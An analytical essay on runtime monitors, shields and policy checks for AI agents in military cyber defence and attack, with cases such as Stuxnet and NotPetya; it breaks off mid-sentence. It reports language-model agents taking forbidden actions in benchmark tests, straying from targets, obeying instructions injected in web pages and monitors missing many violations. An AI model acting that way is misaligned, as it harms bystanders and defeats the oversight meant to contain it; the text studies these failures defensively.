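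However, Fred Schneider of Cornell University observes in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that operating systems often define access too coarsely for the rule somebody wants. An account usually either has authority over a server or does not, and rarely has it for only 15 minutes and only if technicians have checked the map this month. An agent with no authority over servers also cannot isolate an infected one when doing so would save the ward.

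It therefore makes sense to set the outer limit with permissions and enforce the finer conditions inside it with a monitor. Actions that need an analyst's approval can run from a separate account, so the agent never has permission to take them.

The monitor needs protection too. Schneider requires that it check every relevant action and that the program it watches be unable to alter it. In *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) similarly would place a battlefield defensive agent on the device it protects but outside that device's operating system, because malware in the operating system could disable the agent or feed it false information. A monitor that runs under the agent's own account has the same weakness. The agent might shut it down by accident while clearing malware.

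### The ethical governor

The best-known military design for such a monitor is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin and colleagues built for simulated armed robots in 2009. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the part that carries them out. When the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor goes through these steps:

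1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It retrieves the rules in force. Those from the law of war are in a permanent store, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. The mission's rules of engagement are in a temporary one.
3. It checks the prohibitions, and suppresses the attack if it would break any of them.
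4. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one rule requires force in this situation, it suppresses the attack.
5. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would do the least harm. It compares that harm with a limit that rises with the target's military importance. If the harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it suppresses the attack.
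6. It either releases the weapon or reports which rule prevented the attack, so that the robot or a commander can make a new plan.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, and allowed the attack even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

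This shows that software can apply such rules in the right order, but it doesn't show that the results would be lawful, because the team invented the weapon data and the limits on harm. They also assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, which may be the hardest part. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the design.

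### When the action is a network command

The fourth step is worth keeping for cyber agents, since it would stop an agent from isolating machines merely because no rule forbids it. Other parts are harder to transfer because a bomb release is a single event that has to pass through a single component, while a network operation consists of many commands, most of them harmless by themselves. There are also many ways to do the same damage. For example, an agent can cut off a ward by isolating its terminals, changing a firewall, disabling a login or stopping a service. Schneider describes this problem for a rule about sending messages, where the designer has to find every way of sending one, including those deep in the system.

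The monitor also has to keep a record of earlier commands. Switching off one of two login servers may be harmless, but only if the other is still running. The monitor can't use a fixed table of how far each command's effects spread, because that depends on what else relies on the machine.

Refusing a command can also cause harm. If the governor holds fire, bystanders are usually no worse off. But suppose the cyber agent moves a ward to a new name server with two commands, one to turn off the old server and one to turn on the new one. If the monitor allows the first and refuses the second, the ward has no name server. The monitor should check both commands together before the first one runs, or be able to reverse the first.

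### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a breach. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. The rule must therefore meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run of the program without comparing it with other possible runs.
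- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

If a run σ breaks the rule, there must be some step *i* by which the breach has occurred, so that every possible continuation of the first *i* steps of σ also breaks the rule. Computer scientists call such rules "safety properties", although they need not involve danger.

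A monitor can enforce the rule "Never touch a listed machine" by halting the agent just before its first command to such a machine, which is when the breach would happen. This doesn't work for "Restore service eventually". However long the ward has been offline, service could still return in the next minute, so the monitor can never detect a breach, and halting the agent would only prevent it from restoring service.

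This monitor cannot enforce deadlines either. A rule such as "Restore service within 15 minutes" has a definite moment of breach, but stopping the agent does not keep the deadline from passing. Schneider's result is therefore an upper bound on what such monitors can enforce, which is only safety properties and not all of them.

He notes that the difficulty disappears if the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds. A monitor could enforce "take no more than 100 steps before restoring service" by halting the agent at the hundredth step, although the ward would still be offline.

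This matters for the earlier rule that the agent may isolate a machine for at most 15 minutes. The designer can let the monitor itself reconnect the machine when the time is up. Later research confirmed that monitors able to add or suppress actions can enforce more rules than monitors that only halt a program. But such a monitor needs its own permissions and can make mistakes, such as reconnecting a machine that is still infected.

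The first condition excludes rules about what outsiders may infer. Whether the agent's messages reveal who is in hospital depends on what it would have sent if other patients had been there, and a single run cannot show that. A designer can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a patient file". The monitor then needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the agent opens a patient file, and blocks every message from then on. That would protect the patients' privacy but also block the agent's call to the analyst for help.

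Monitors of this kind are easy to combine because several running together enforce all their rules. A force could put the prohibitions from the law of war in one monitor and those from its rules of engagement in another, and have different people check each. Open-ended duties to act, such as protecting patients or repairing damage, still need a person or system to carry them out.

### Shielding

A monitor that blocks only the final, forbidden step may intervene too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Their method, called a shield, uses a model of what could happen next to remove actions that might make a breach unavoidable. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The shield either gives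 the program a list of allowed actions or corrects its bad choices, interfering as little as possible.

The shield allows an action only if every possible next state leaves a safe course open. To find out which states are safe, the designer works backwards by elimination:

1. Start with all the states that the rule does not forbid.
2. Remove any state in which every action open to the agent could lead outside the remaining set.
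3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

If *S*ₖ is the set of states that remain after *k* rounds, then *S*ₖ₊₁ contains the states in *S*ₖ from which at least one action can lead only to states in *S*ₖ. When the set stops shrinking, it is the safe set, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it.

Suppose the hospital's wards reach their records through two gateways, machines that pass traffic between networks. One gateway is enough, so the rule forbids only the state where both are off. Each gateway is clean, infected or off. The agent moves first and may wait or switch off one gateway. An intruder may then do nothing, use an infected gateway to infect a clean one, or switch off an infected one. Rebuilding a gateway takes a day, so a gateway stays off once it has been switched off.

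| State of the two gateways | What the agent's choices can lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One infected, one off | Both off, whether the agent waits or acts | Removed in round 1 |
| Both infected | One infected and one off, whether the agent waits or acts | Removed in round 2 |
| One clean, one infected | One clean and one off, if the agent switches off the infected one | Safe |
| One clean, one off | No change, if the agent waits | Safe |
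| Both clean | No change, if the agent waits | Safe |

When one gateway is infected, the shield therefore allows the agent only to switch that gateway off. A simple monitor would also let the agent wait, since waiting doesn't switch anything off. The intruder could then infect the second gateway and switch off both, and the wards would lose their records even though the agent had issued no forbidden command.

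The shield prevents only the forbidden state, so it would let the agent switch off one of two clean gateways for no reason. That would be a bad decision, but the wards would still have the other gateway.

Suppose the intruder has a stolen password and can infect a clean gateway from outside at any time. The second round then also removes "one clean, one off", because the last working gateway could become infected. The third removes "one clean, one infected", and the fourth removes "both clean". No states are left, so no shield can enforce the rule.

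*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) suggests lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. Engineers may do better to change the network. If the agent could rebuild a gateway in a single turn, the elimination would remove no states, even with the stolen password. The example also shows how much the guarantee depends on the model. A designer who didn't know about the password would have calculated the first table and trusted it.

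### Accepting some risk

When an absolute guarantee is impossible, designers can set a limit on risk. Koenighofer and colleagues used a shield that lets the agent take an action if the agent could afterwards still keep the probability of reaching a forbidden state within a fixed number of steps below a threshold. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that wind could blow into buildings. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour. Shields with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned a higher reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

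Such a shield assesses each step separately, so small risks can add up. If an agent takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of cutting off a ward, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. A commander who wants to limit the risk of a whole operation needs a separate limit on the total.

The designer also has to decide what the system should do if it leaves the safe set anyway. For a drone, Koenighofer and colleagues suggest braking or landing. A network has no obvious equivalent. Kott allows a defensive agent to contact a remote controller, enter a fail-safe mode or, in exceptional cases, destroy itself, but an agent that deletes itself leaves the malware in place. In an imagined scenario by De Lucia and colleagues, an agent detects possible malware but gets no reply from its command centre or from other agents. It confines the suspected malware to a honeypot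 instead of destroying it, because the identification is uncertain. Confinement is a better model for a fallback because somebody can reverse it.

### Tests on cyber-defence agents

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) applied shielding to a simulated network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The rules were that the database and the backup server must never be compromised or destroyed at the same time, and that at least three machines must stay in operation. The attacker could take only a limited number of destructive actions.

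The elimination showed that the defender could always comply in all five versions of the network and its rules. Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacking and a defending program against each other, with the shield in place. In two versions with nearly identical structural scores, an average of 80.7 per cent of machines were clean in one and 22.7 per cent in the other. The shield kept its rules even in the worse version, so a force that measured only breaches would have rated the two versions as equally good.

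The model also assumes that both players can observe the full state of the network, even though it includes a status for machines that an attacker has compromised without the defender noticing. A real shield would not have this advantage and would have to work from what the sensors detect.

The model's size is another obstacle. It has 150,000 states, and each extra machine multiplies that number by five. With the same rules, ten machines would give about 470 million states and 15 would give about 1.5 trillion. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. A shield for the logistics network could therefore cover the hospital's gateways and a few servers, but not 10,000 machines individually.

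*SOCpilot* (2026) tested a simpler check on language models that proposed responses to security incidents. Models from two providers received the same written policy but broke it at different rates in their proposals. All the violations concerned actions that needed approval. The check was deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. It reduced violations almost to zero, and the plans still covered the tasks. This is good evidence for enforcing approval rules with ordinary code. But the incidents never triggered the rules on compulsory steps or the order of steps, so *SOCpilot* provides no evidence about those rules.

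### Tests of rules for language-model agents

Most other experiments used office, customer service or programming tasks. Their violation rates don't apply to military networks, but they help compare the places where a designer can put a constraint.

Instructions greatly reduce violations but still leave many. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke forbidden actions. The agent took such actions in 98.5 per cent of episodes without the policy and in 14.8 per cent with the policy in its instructions. A second model, trained as a guard, reduced the rate to 8.2 per cent. Such a guard monitors the agent separately, but it can misread a case much as the agent can.

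Instructions work less well if the agent lacks the facts it needs to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gave agents general rules but withheld details about the particular people and objects involved. The rules reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 per cent. An agent ordered to spare medical machines faces a similar problem if it has no reliable list of them.

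Fixed checks on each action can do better. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a written policy into checks that run whenever an agent tries to use a tool, such as a booking system. Violations per data change fell by a factor of 26 on airline tasks and 4.5 on retail tasks. These figures assume that customers had to confirm every change separately. The policy could also be read as letting them confirm several at once, and on that reading the factors were 14 and 2.6.

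The agent also did much less with the checks in place, which these rates do not show. On the airline tasks it made 116 changes instead of 353, because the checks refused 226 attempts. About 61 per cent of the refusals were because the customer had not given confirmation. On the invented network, an analyst would have to supply such confirmations, taking ten minutes for each.

Checking adds little time or expense. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also used airline and retail tasks and found that enforcement preserved task success. Average running time changed by less than 7 per cent and the cost of using the models by less than 4 per cent. With 32 agents working at once, the median check took less than a millisecond, so there would be time for it even during a very fast intrusion. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks can even increase task success, because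 some forbidden actions would have corrupted data and made the task impossible to finish.

How many breaches a monitor catches depends heavily on where it checks for them. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun reported that explicit rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90 per cent of their tests with programming agents. *ActPlane* (2026) built a harder test from 38 rules for software projects, with breaches that were difficult to detect. Three methods each detected only 34 to 40 per cent of the violations in that test: matching tool requests against fixed patterns, which *ActPlane* attributes to *AgentSpec*; having a language model judge each request; and tracking the flow of data between tools.

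*ActPlane*'s own monitor works inside the operating system and detected 77.2 per cent of the violations. A likely reason for the difference is that a request may contain only "run this script", while the operating system handles every file the script opens and every connection it makes.

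## What limits can be built into an offensive cyber operation?

An attacker can limit which machines an operation damages, how far and how long the software spreads, who starts and stops it, and whether anyone can undo the result. These limits are harder to enforce than on the attacker's own network because the software runs on somebody else's computers, where the attacker cannot rely on a protected monitor or set the network's permissions. Most limits therefore have to be built into the software or sent to it over a link that the enemy may cut.

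### Six limits and the harm each addresses

The hypothetical port attack, which disables a military scheduling server for six hours at night, illustrates what each limit does. In this example, the port's network has 2,000 machines, and ferry companies use many of them.

Positive identification means that the software damages a machine only if it matches a description of the target. This reduces the risk of hitting the wrong machine, and limiting how far the software spreads reduces it further. If the description also fits one unrelated machine in 100,000, software that reaches 10 million machines will wrongly match about 100 of them. If it reaches only the port's 2,000 machines, the expected number is 0.02.

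A limit on spread also protects the machines that the software only passes through. Even copies that do nothing else use up processing power and network capacity, and owners have to remove them. The safest design is software that cannot copy itself at all. If it has to, limiting how many times each copy can spread is not enough to control the total. Melissa, a virus from 1999, sent itself to only 50 entries in each victim's address book. If every recipient had opened it and no address had come up twice, the fourth round alone would have produced 6.25 million messages.

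An expiry date can stop software from acting after its purpose has ended. Without one, a forgotten copy might disable the port's server years later, when the server handles only ferries. The software can check the date without contacting the attacker, provided the machine's clock is right. Designers still have to choose what happens on that date, because refusing to infect new machines, disabling the harmful part and deleting existing copies are separate functions.

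With human activation, the software waits until a person triggers it. That person can first check whether the server still has a military use and whether the ferries have started carrying evacuees. A stop command lets somebody end the attack if it causes unexpected harm.

Both depend on a working link. If the link fails and the attack continues, nobody can stop it. It is safer for the software to halt unless it receives fresh permission at set intervals. With hourly renewal, the port attack could run for at most an hour after losing contact. Duqu, an espionage program found in 2011, worked somewhat like this. Its copies removed themselves after a set number of days unless the operators extended the period. The operators probably wanted to avoid discovery rather than to protect anyone.

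The sixth limit is to make the effects reversible, so that the attack doesn't keep causing harm after it has served its purpose, for example by leaving the port without its server the next morning.

### The framework of 2013

*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveys malicious software from 1982 onwards and finds limits even in some of the earliest viruses. It classifies limits by whether the software or a person makes the decision. With a passive limit, the software checks its surroundings and follows rules in its own code. With an active limit, a person outside decides and sends a command or new code. A hybrid limit combines the two. For example, the software might contact its operators only if a machine matches a given description.

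The framework then assigns the limits to five layers of cyberspace, which it calls planes:

| Layer | What it covers | Example of a limit | Usual kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic | The target's location | Somebody has to be on site to introduce the software | Active |
| Physical | Hardware and attached devices | Act only if the machine controls a certain kind of equipment | Passive |
| Logical | Programs, settings, network addresses and clocks | Act only on one network and before a set date | Passive |
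| Persona | Accounts and online identities | Act only where a certain organisation has an account | Passive, or active if a person checks the identity |
| Supervisory | The people and systems in command | Wait for an order, and stop when told | Active or hybrid |

When checks cover several layers, one check can catch an error that another misses. A network address may have passed to a new owner, but that owner is unlikely to have the same equipment and accounts. The checks are less independent if organisations buy the same system from the same contractor, because a civilian port might then match the military one on both hardware and software.

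Raymond and colleagues class a counter that stops software after a fixed number of copies as an active limit. By their own definition it is passive, because no person decides anything while it runs. A commander who hears that a limit is "active" may assume that somebody is watching.

Raymond and colleagues also match controls to four unwanted effects. Two of these, infecting the wrong machines and damaging them, concern bystanders. The other two are outsiders learning which software flaw the weapon used and tracing the weapon to its makers. Controls against these two protect the attacker, and hiding who made a weapon also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

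### Two conditions for a targetable weapon

In 2017 the computer scientists Steven Bellovin and Susan Landau and the security scholar Herbert Lin set two conditions for a cyber weapon that an attacker can use discriminately:

1. The attacker can direct it against explicitly designated targets.
2. When the attacker does so, it minimises significant harm to everything else.

The first condition concerns the weapon, while the second depends heavily on the target's surroundings. Suppose the port's scheduling server and the ferry booking system both rely on one login server. A weapon that disables only that login server meets the first condition but also stops ferry bookings. Whether the attack is lawful then depends on whether it is proportionate, which the two conditions do not determine.

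Bellovin and colleagues also point out that damaging a system can cause more harm elsewhere than destroying it. If the ferry companies lose contact with the scheduling server, they can fall back on a printed timetable. If the server keeps running but sends wrong times, two ferries may head for the same berth, so the milder attack can be more dangerous for civilians.

Dave Aitel, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency (NSA), criticised a draft of this work in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016). He objected that the draft's definition of a weapon covered copying data as well as causing damage. The published version has separate terms for espionage and attack, but its definition of a weapon still covers software that only copies data.

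Aitel's point about targets is more serious. An attacker may designate "people who visit this website" without knowing how many there are or where they live. The visitors to a military unit's page, for instance, probably include soldiers' parents. Network addresses are also poor boundaries, since they change hands and several people can share one. In both cases, a weapon can follow its target description exactly and still reach civilians. Aitel also notes that modern tools routinely apply complicated conditions that would be very hard to build into a traditional weapon, and he does not think that software discriminates badly in general.

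Aitel also rejected the warning that others might reuse a weapon after its release, and asked whether anyone had ever turned Stuxnet's code into another weapon. Within a year, there was a partial counterexample: NotPetya spread using EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the NSA, though it did not reuse Stuxnet's code.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a self-copying program, that slowed much of the early internet. It infected only certain kinds of computer, and it checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would defeat the worm by faking a positive answer, so he had it ignore the check one time in seven. According to Raymond and colleagues, who draw on Eugene Spafford's analysis from the time, he also tested the worm too little and misjudged how fast it would spread.

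A check that works six times in seven is not enough, because it slows the growth in copies without setting a maximum. Suppose every machine already has a copy, and each copy tries to infect seven machines an hour. Without the check, all seven attempts would leave an extra copy. With it, one does on average. The number of copies still doubles every hour, and after five hours each machine is running an average of 32 copies.

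Morris weakened his limit because it conflicted with his aim of making the worm hard to remove. A military designer faces the same temptation, since nearly every limit gives the defender a way to stop the attack or makes the attack more likely to fail.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet had much stricter limits on damage than on spread. It changed only certain models of Siemens industrial controller, and only if they were connected to a particular arrangement of equipment. One version of this check required at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set a motor's speed, from either of two specific manufacturers. The worm still installed itself on other machines but left industrial equipment alone.

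The *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis of the worm's code by the security company Symantec, counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, about 40,000 of them outside Iran. It traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, and described the additional infections as probable collateral damage from the worm's many ways of spreading.

Carvelli, in an article for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, goes further and claims that Stuxnet irreversibly damaged industrial control systems around the world. The technical analyses do not support this, because the harmful part of Stuxnet required a very specific configuration. The infections still took time to remove. If cleaning each computer took two hours, the owners of 100,000 computers spent 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work.

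Sources disagree about whether Stuxnet's limits on USB sticks worked. Raymond and colleagues, citing the security writer Bruce Schneier, write that a copy should have deleted itself from a stick after three infections or after 21 days, but that neither function worked. Symantec's researchers, who analyzed the code, describe the limit of three infections as one reason the worm spread slowly from each machine. One of them, Eric Chien, also described the 21-day limit as working, according to Hot Air's *Stuxnet and the shadow war against Iran's nuclear program* (2010).

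Symantec's evidence is more direct, although a limit written into code can fail in practice. The number of infections also does not show whether the limits worked. Stuxnet spread through local networks and engineering files as well, so it could have reached 100,000 machines even if both limits on USB sticks had worked. The limit of three also applied to each stick, and every newly infected computer could infect more sticks.

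Stuxnet's expiry date is better documented. Symantec found that the worm would not infect a machine after 24 June 2012. Researchers at Kaspersky, another security company, said the date ended its spread by USB stick, though the program was not dead (Lemos, 2012). Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, wrote that the worm would also delete itself on that date. The evidence for deletion is weaker, because the check Symantec describes only makes the program exit without installing itself. The date also came too late to contain the worm, because the version behind 69 per cent of the infections in Symantec's samples dates from March 2010, more than two years earlier.

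An earlier version of Stuxnet had tighter limits. It spread only inside project files for the Siemens software, and it stopped infecting machines in July 2009. According to OTbase's *The Stuxnet Story*, people carried it into the plant on laptops or USB sticks. Later versions reached more machines because their makers gave them more ways to spread. The wide spread was therefore at least partly a choice, whether or not a limit also failed.

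### NotPetya

The NotPetya malware had neither a narrow target nor an effective limit on its spread. In June 2017 attackers distributed it through updates to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. It then copied itself from machine to machine and made their data unusable. The United States and Britain later attributed the attack to Russia's military.

NotPetya spread mainly within the networks it had entered, instead of searching the whole internet for victims. This did not confine it to one region, because a multinational company's internal network can connect offices on several continents. It reached the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania through such links. It also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

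In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. He puts Merck's loss at $870 million, that of FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express at $400 million, the building-materials company Saint-Gobain's at $384 million and Maersk's at $300 million. The White House total is a rough estimate, but the four companies' own figures, which add up to almost $2 billion, show how far the harm went beyond Ukraine. Inside the country, the victims included banks, power companies and at least four hospitals in Kyiv.

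Like the Morris worm, NotPetya checked for an existing copy of itself. Researchers could protect a single machine by planting the sign it looked for, but they found no command that would stop it everywhere. The attack looked reversible because its message to victims demanded a ransom for restoring their files, but its makers had no working way to restore them.

One of NotPetya's methods of spreading used a tool that the NSA had developed and an unknown group had published two months earlier. This undermines Aitel's claim that reuse was not a real risk. But that tool had leaked, and Bellovin and colleagues worried mainly that victims would recover weapons used against them. There is some evidence that this happens too. Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, its name for a group of hackers linked to China, had used versions of the NSA's tools since 2016, perhaps after observing them in an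 attack.

### Can an attacker undo the damage?

In *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (2010), Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes attacks that the attacker can undo faster and better than the victim could by restoring backups. He argues that this is possible with cyberattacks, unlike bombing, because correct data can replace damaged data. If an attack turns out too strong, the attacker can reverse part of it before the fighting ends.

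Rowe argues that a state might choose reversible attacks because it would owe less in reparations and its enemy might respond with reversible attacks too. A neutral body such as the United Nations could hold the key to locked data and supervise the repair, perhaps restoring each side's systems in stages so that neither gains an advantage.

Rowe also recognises that restoring data cannot undo some harms, such as a patient's death. During the 2008 cyberattacks on Georgia, the government had trouble informing citizens about the invasion, and restoring the websites later could not give people the warnings they had missed. Victims may also still distrust their computers long after the repair.

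Reversal can also fail for practical reasons. A victim that disconnects its network, which is often the right response, also shuts out the attacker's repair. If the victim restores incompatible backups, the planned reversal may no longer work. The port's engineers would also have little reason to run a repair program from the force that had just attacked them. A neutral supervisor might help, but having the server recover by itself after six hours is more reliable. The recovery has to happen before the software expires, because deleting the program at expiry may also delete the means of reversal.

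In *War Crimes from Cyber-Weapons*, Rowe warns that cyber weapons can spread so easily that they become nearly as uncontrollable as biological ones. He recommends that attackers target precisely, make the effects reversible and identify themselves. Forces that value secrecy would find the last recommendation hard to accept.

Reversible attacks could further tempt leaders to use force sooner. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), the cyber conflict researcher Max Smeets says that an attacker who can reverse collateral damage has "more options for usage". Rowe raises the same worry and replies that attacks still carry risks such as sanctions and retaliation. Those risks are a weak deterrent if leaders expect to undo the damage before anyone retaliates. A force should therefore approve an attack only if it would be justified even without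 reversal, and treat reversal as protection against mistakes.

### What the attacker has to know first

Setting a precise limit requires detailed information about the target. Stuxnet's designers had to learn how the plant was built before they could write a test for a particular arrangement of equipment. Symantec's researchers think the designers first needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or an earlier program may have stolen. The designers would then have needed a copy of the industrial equipment to test the code on. The researchers estimate the work may have taken six months and involved five to ten core developers and many other people.

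Much of this information is available only from inside the target's network. To find out whether the port's login server also supports the ferries, the force may have to break into the port's network and perhaps the ferry companies' as well. The duty to spare civilians can thus become a reason to enter civilian systems, where the intruders may crash something or copy private data. If the port discovers them, it can't tell whether they came to plan an attack or to avoid harming the ferries. Ben Buchanan similarly argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that states' intrusions can look like preparation for an attack even when their purpose is defensive.

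The information also goes out of date. Carvelli notes that networks change constantly and that the indirect effects of an attack are hard to foresee. A force that mapped the port in March and attacks in June would be relying on three-month-old facts about the ferries unless it kept its access and checked again. Setting better limits therefore requires staying inside the network longer. A force that cannot learn what depends on a target cannot claim to have limited the harm, which is a good reason to reject some operations altogether.

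### When an agent chooses its own route

The limits on Stuxnet's damage worked because its designers had decided in advance what its harmful code would do. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that designers cannot fix a language-model agent's actions in advance, because it may act differently each time it runs. Their paper is about testing computer systems for weaknesses, but the same problem applies to a military attack.

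Stuxnet could spread through thousands of office computers because the code that spread it left most of them usable. An autonomous agent's movement through a network is harder to separate from its attack. The agent may overload an old controller while scanning the network, or disable a contractor's firewall that blocks its path. A check that identifies the target just before the final attack would come too late to prevent either.

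Limits placed outside the model are the most durable. If the model runs on the attacker's own servers and sends its commands over a link, a gateway on those servers can block unapproved addresses, end the agent's access at a set time or cut the link. Large models still need more computing power than most targets have, which favours this arrangement. But the gateway directly controls only the first step. If the agent takes over a contractor's computer and works from there, the gateway may register only permitted traffic to the contractor. The attacker loses even this control if the agent runs on the target's machines, and Happe and colleagues cite research in which small, locally run models achieved competitive results.

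Human activation also becomes a weaker limit, because the person who triggers the final attack may know the target only from the agent's report, and by then the agent has already affected every machine along the way. The agent's changes can be reversed only if somebody knows what they were. The designer could restrict the agent to a short list of actions, each with a tested way to undo it. This would probably be the most effective limit, but it would remove much of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

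Happe and colleagues describe two further ways limits can fail after release. Somebody may replace the model with a more capable one that gets around safeguards strong enough for the old one, even if the rest of the tool is unchanged. An agent may also follow instructions in text it reads, such as a command on a web page to attack another site. Stuxnet's target test did not involve interpreting text written by outsiders. Agents have also strayed from their assigned targets without being given such instructions, so the force needs to test the limits again with every new model.

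### Attack without real-time control

The limits described so far support a legal argument that software may carry out an attack without anyone controlling it in real time, but only if all these conditions hold:

- People have confirmed beforehand that the target is a military objective.
- Technical data identify the target reliably.
- The target has no connection to civilian systems.
- Its surroundings are stable, and the planners can rule out harm to civilians.
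- The software is reliable, and people can predict and explain what it does.
- The software suspends or abandons the attack if there is doubt.

On this view, people must keep some real-time control in all other cases. They need more control if the software adapts, the surroundings change quickly, or nobody planned the attack in advance.

These conditions may seem stricter than the law, since proportionality permits some expected harm to civilians and does not require an artillery crew to rule it out before firing. But software that copies itself may have no limit on how far it can spread, unlike an artillery shell, which has a limited range. If nobody can intervene, it makes sense to judge the operation by the worst harm it could plausibly do as well as by the harm the planners expect.

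Some lawyers think Stuxnet would probably have met the conditions if the attack had taken place during an armed conflict. That is plausible for the part that damaged centrifuges, since it had a specific target and the plant's control network was cut off from the internet. It is much less convincing for the way the worm spread. Isolating the network protects civilians from the final attack, but it also means the software has to arrive through other people's computers or be carried in by someone. The later versions passed through tens of thousands of machines outside Iran, and their makers could not have known what all those machines did. The earlier version, which relied on project files and people to carry it, comes closer to meeting the conditions.

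The port attack does not qualify, because the military server shares a network with the ferries. Even with a six-hour limit, a person would have to watch the attack and be able to stop it. An agent that finds its own targets, as in the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE scenario, fails the first condition even if it behaves as intended. It could meet that condition only if it stopped at each new target and waited for a person to confirm the target.

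## What may a defensive system do on its own?

A defensive system may reasonably act alone when a mistake would do little harm and somebody could quickly undo it. This covers much of the work inside a force's own network, but not all, because disconnecting the wrong machine can injure people. Hitting back at an outside computer is far harder to leave to software, because whether it is lawful often depends on who is attacking and how serious the attack is.

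### Responses in order of possible harm

The agent on the invented logistics network can record an event, isolate a machine, block an outside address or send commands to an outside machine. The harm from a mistake generally rises in that order, but it also depends on which machine the agent isolates and what its commands do to the outside machine.

| Response | Who a mistake could hurt | What the agent could do alone |
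|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Hardly anyone, if the record stays private | Act every time |
| Isolate an office computer | Its user | Act, for up to 15 minutes |
| Block an outside address | Anyone on the network who needs it, and strangers who share it | Act briefly, unless an essential service uses the address |
| Isolate a machine that others depend on, or delete or repair its software | Patients, drivers and others who may not know the machine exists | Propose, and act only in emergencies that a commander has defined |
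| Enter an outside computer to trace an attack | The computer's owner | Propose |
| Change or disable an outside computer | Its owner, and anyone who relies on it | Propose, with the evidence |

Which defensive action does the least harm can depend on the case. Mobile phone companies often give many customers the same public address, so blocking one address may shut out hundreds of people who have done nothing wrong. Isolating a spare laptop would do less harm.

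### How defence at home can hurt people

In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus program to mistake a normal part of Windows XP for a virus. Many computers crashed or kept restarting. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and stopped treating emergency patients who had no traumatic injuries. A single wrong identification by a program meant to protect these computers caused the disruption, without any attack.

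A vehicle is a harder case because the harm from a defensive response can change within seconds. In a modern truck, small computers control the engine, brakes and power steering, and exchange messages over an internal network. If one of them sends false messages, silencing it might save the crew. But if the truck is going down a mountain road, losing the power steering might kill them, even if the agent correctly detected malware. If the truck were parked, the same response would only delay its departure. The agent therefore has to check how fast the truck is moving as well as whether it is infected.

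### Why most alarms are false

The harm from mistakes also depends on how often the agent makes them. Suppose the invented network produces 100,000 events a day, 10 of them hostile. The agent's detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8 per cent

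Of the network's 109 daily alarms, 11 in every 12 are false. The detector correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of harmless events, but harmless events outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to one, so most alarms come from the remaining 0.1 per cent.

If the detector caught all 10 attacks, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 9 per cent. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of harmless events, there would be about 10 false alarms and the share would rise to 47 per cent. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) likewise concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

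Five of the 109 alarms concern hospital machines. If these are as likely to be real as the others, an agent that isolated the machine every time would do so needlessly about 32 times a week and in response to a real attack about three times.

### When is a response worth the risk?

Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harms compare. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a response prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that the response does if it isn't. Over many similar alarms, the response prevents an average harm of *p* × *H* and causes an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*. It does more good than harm if

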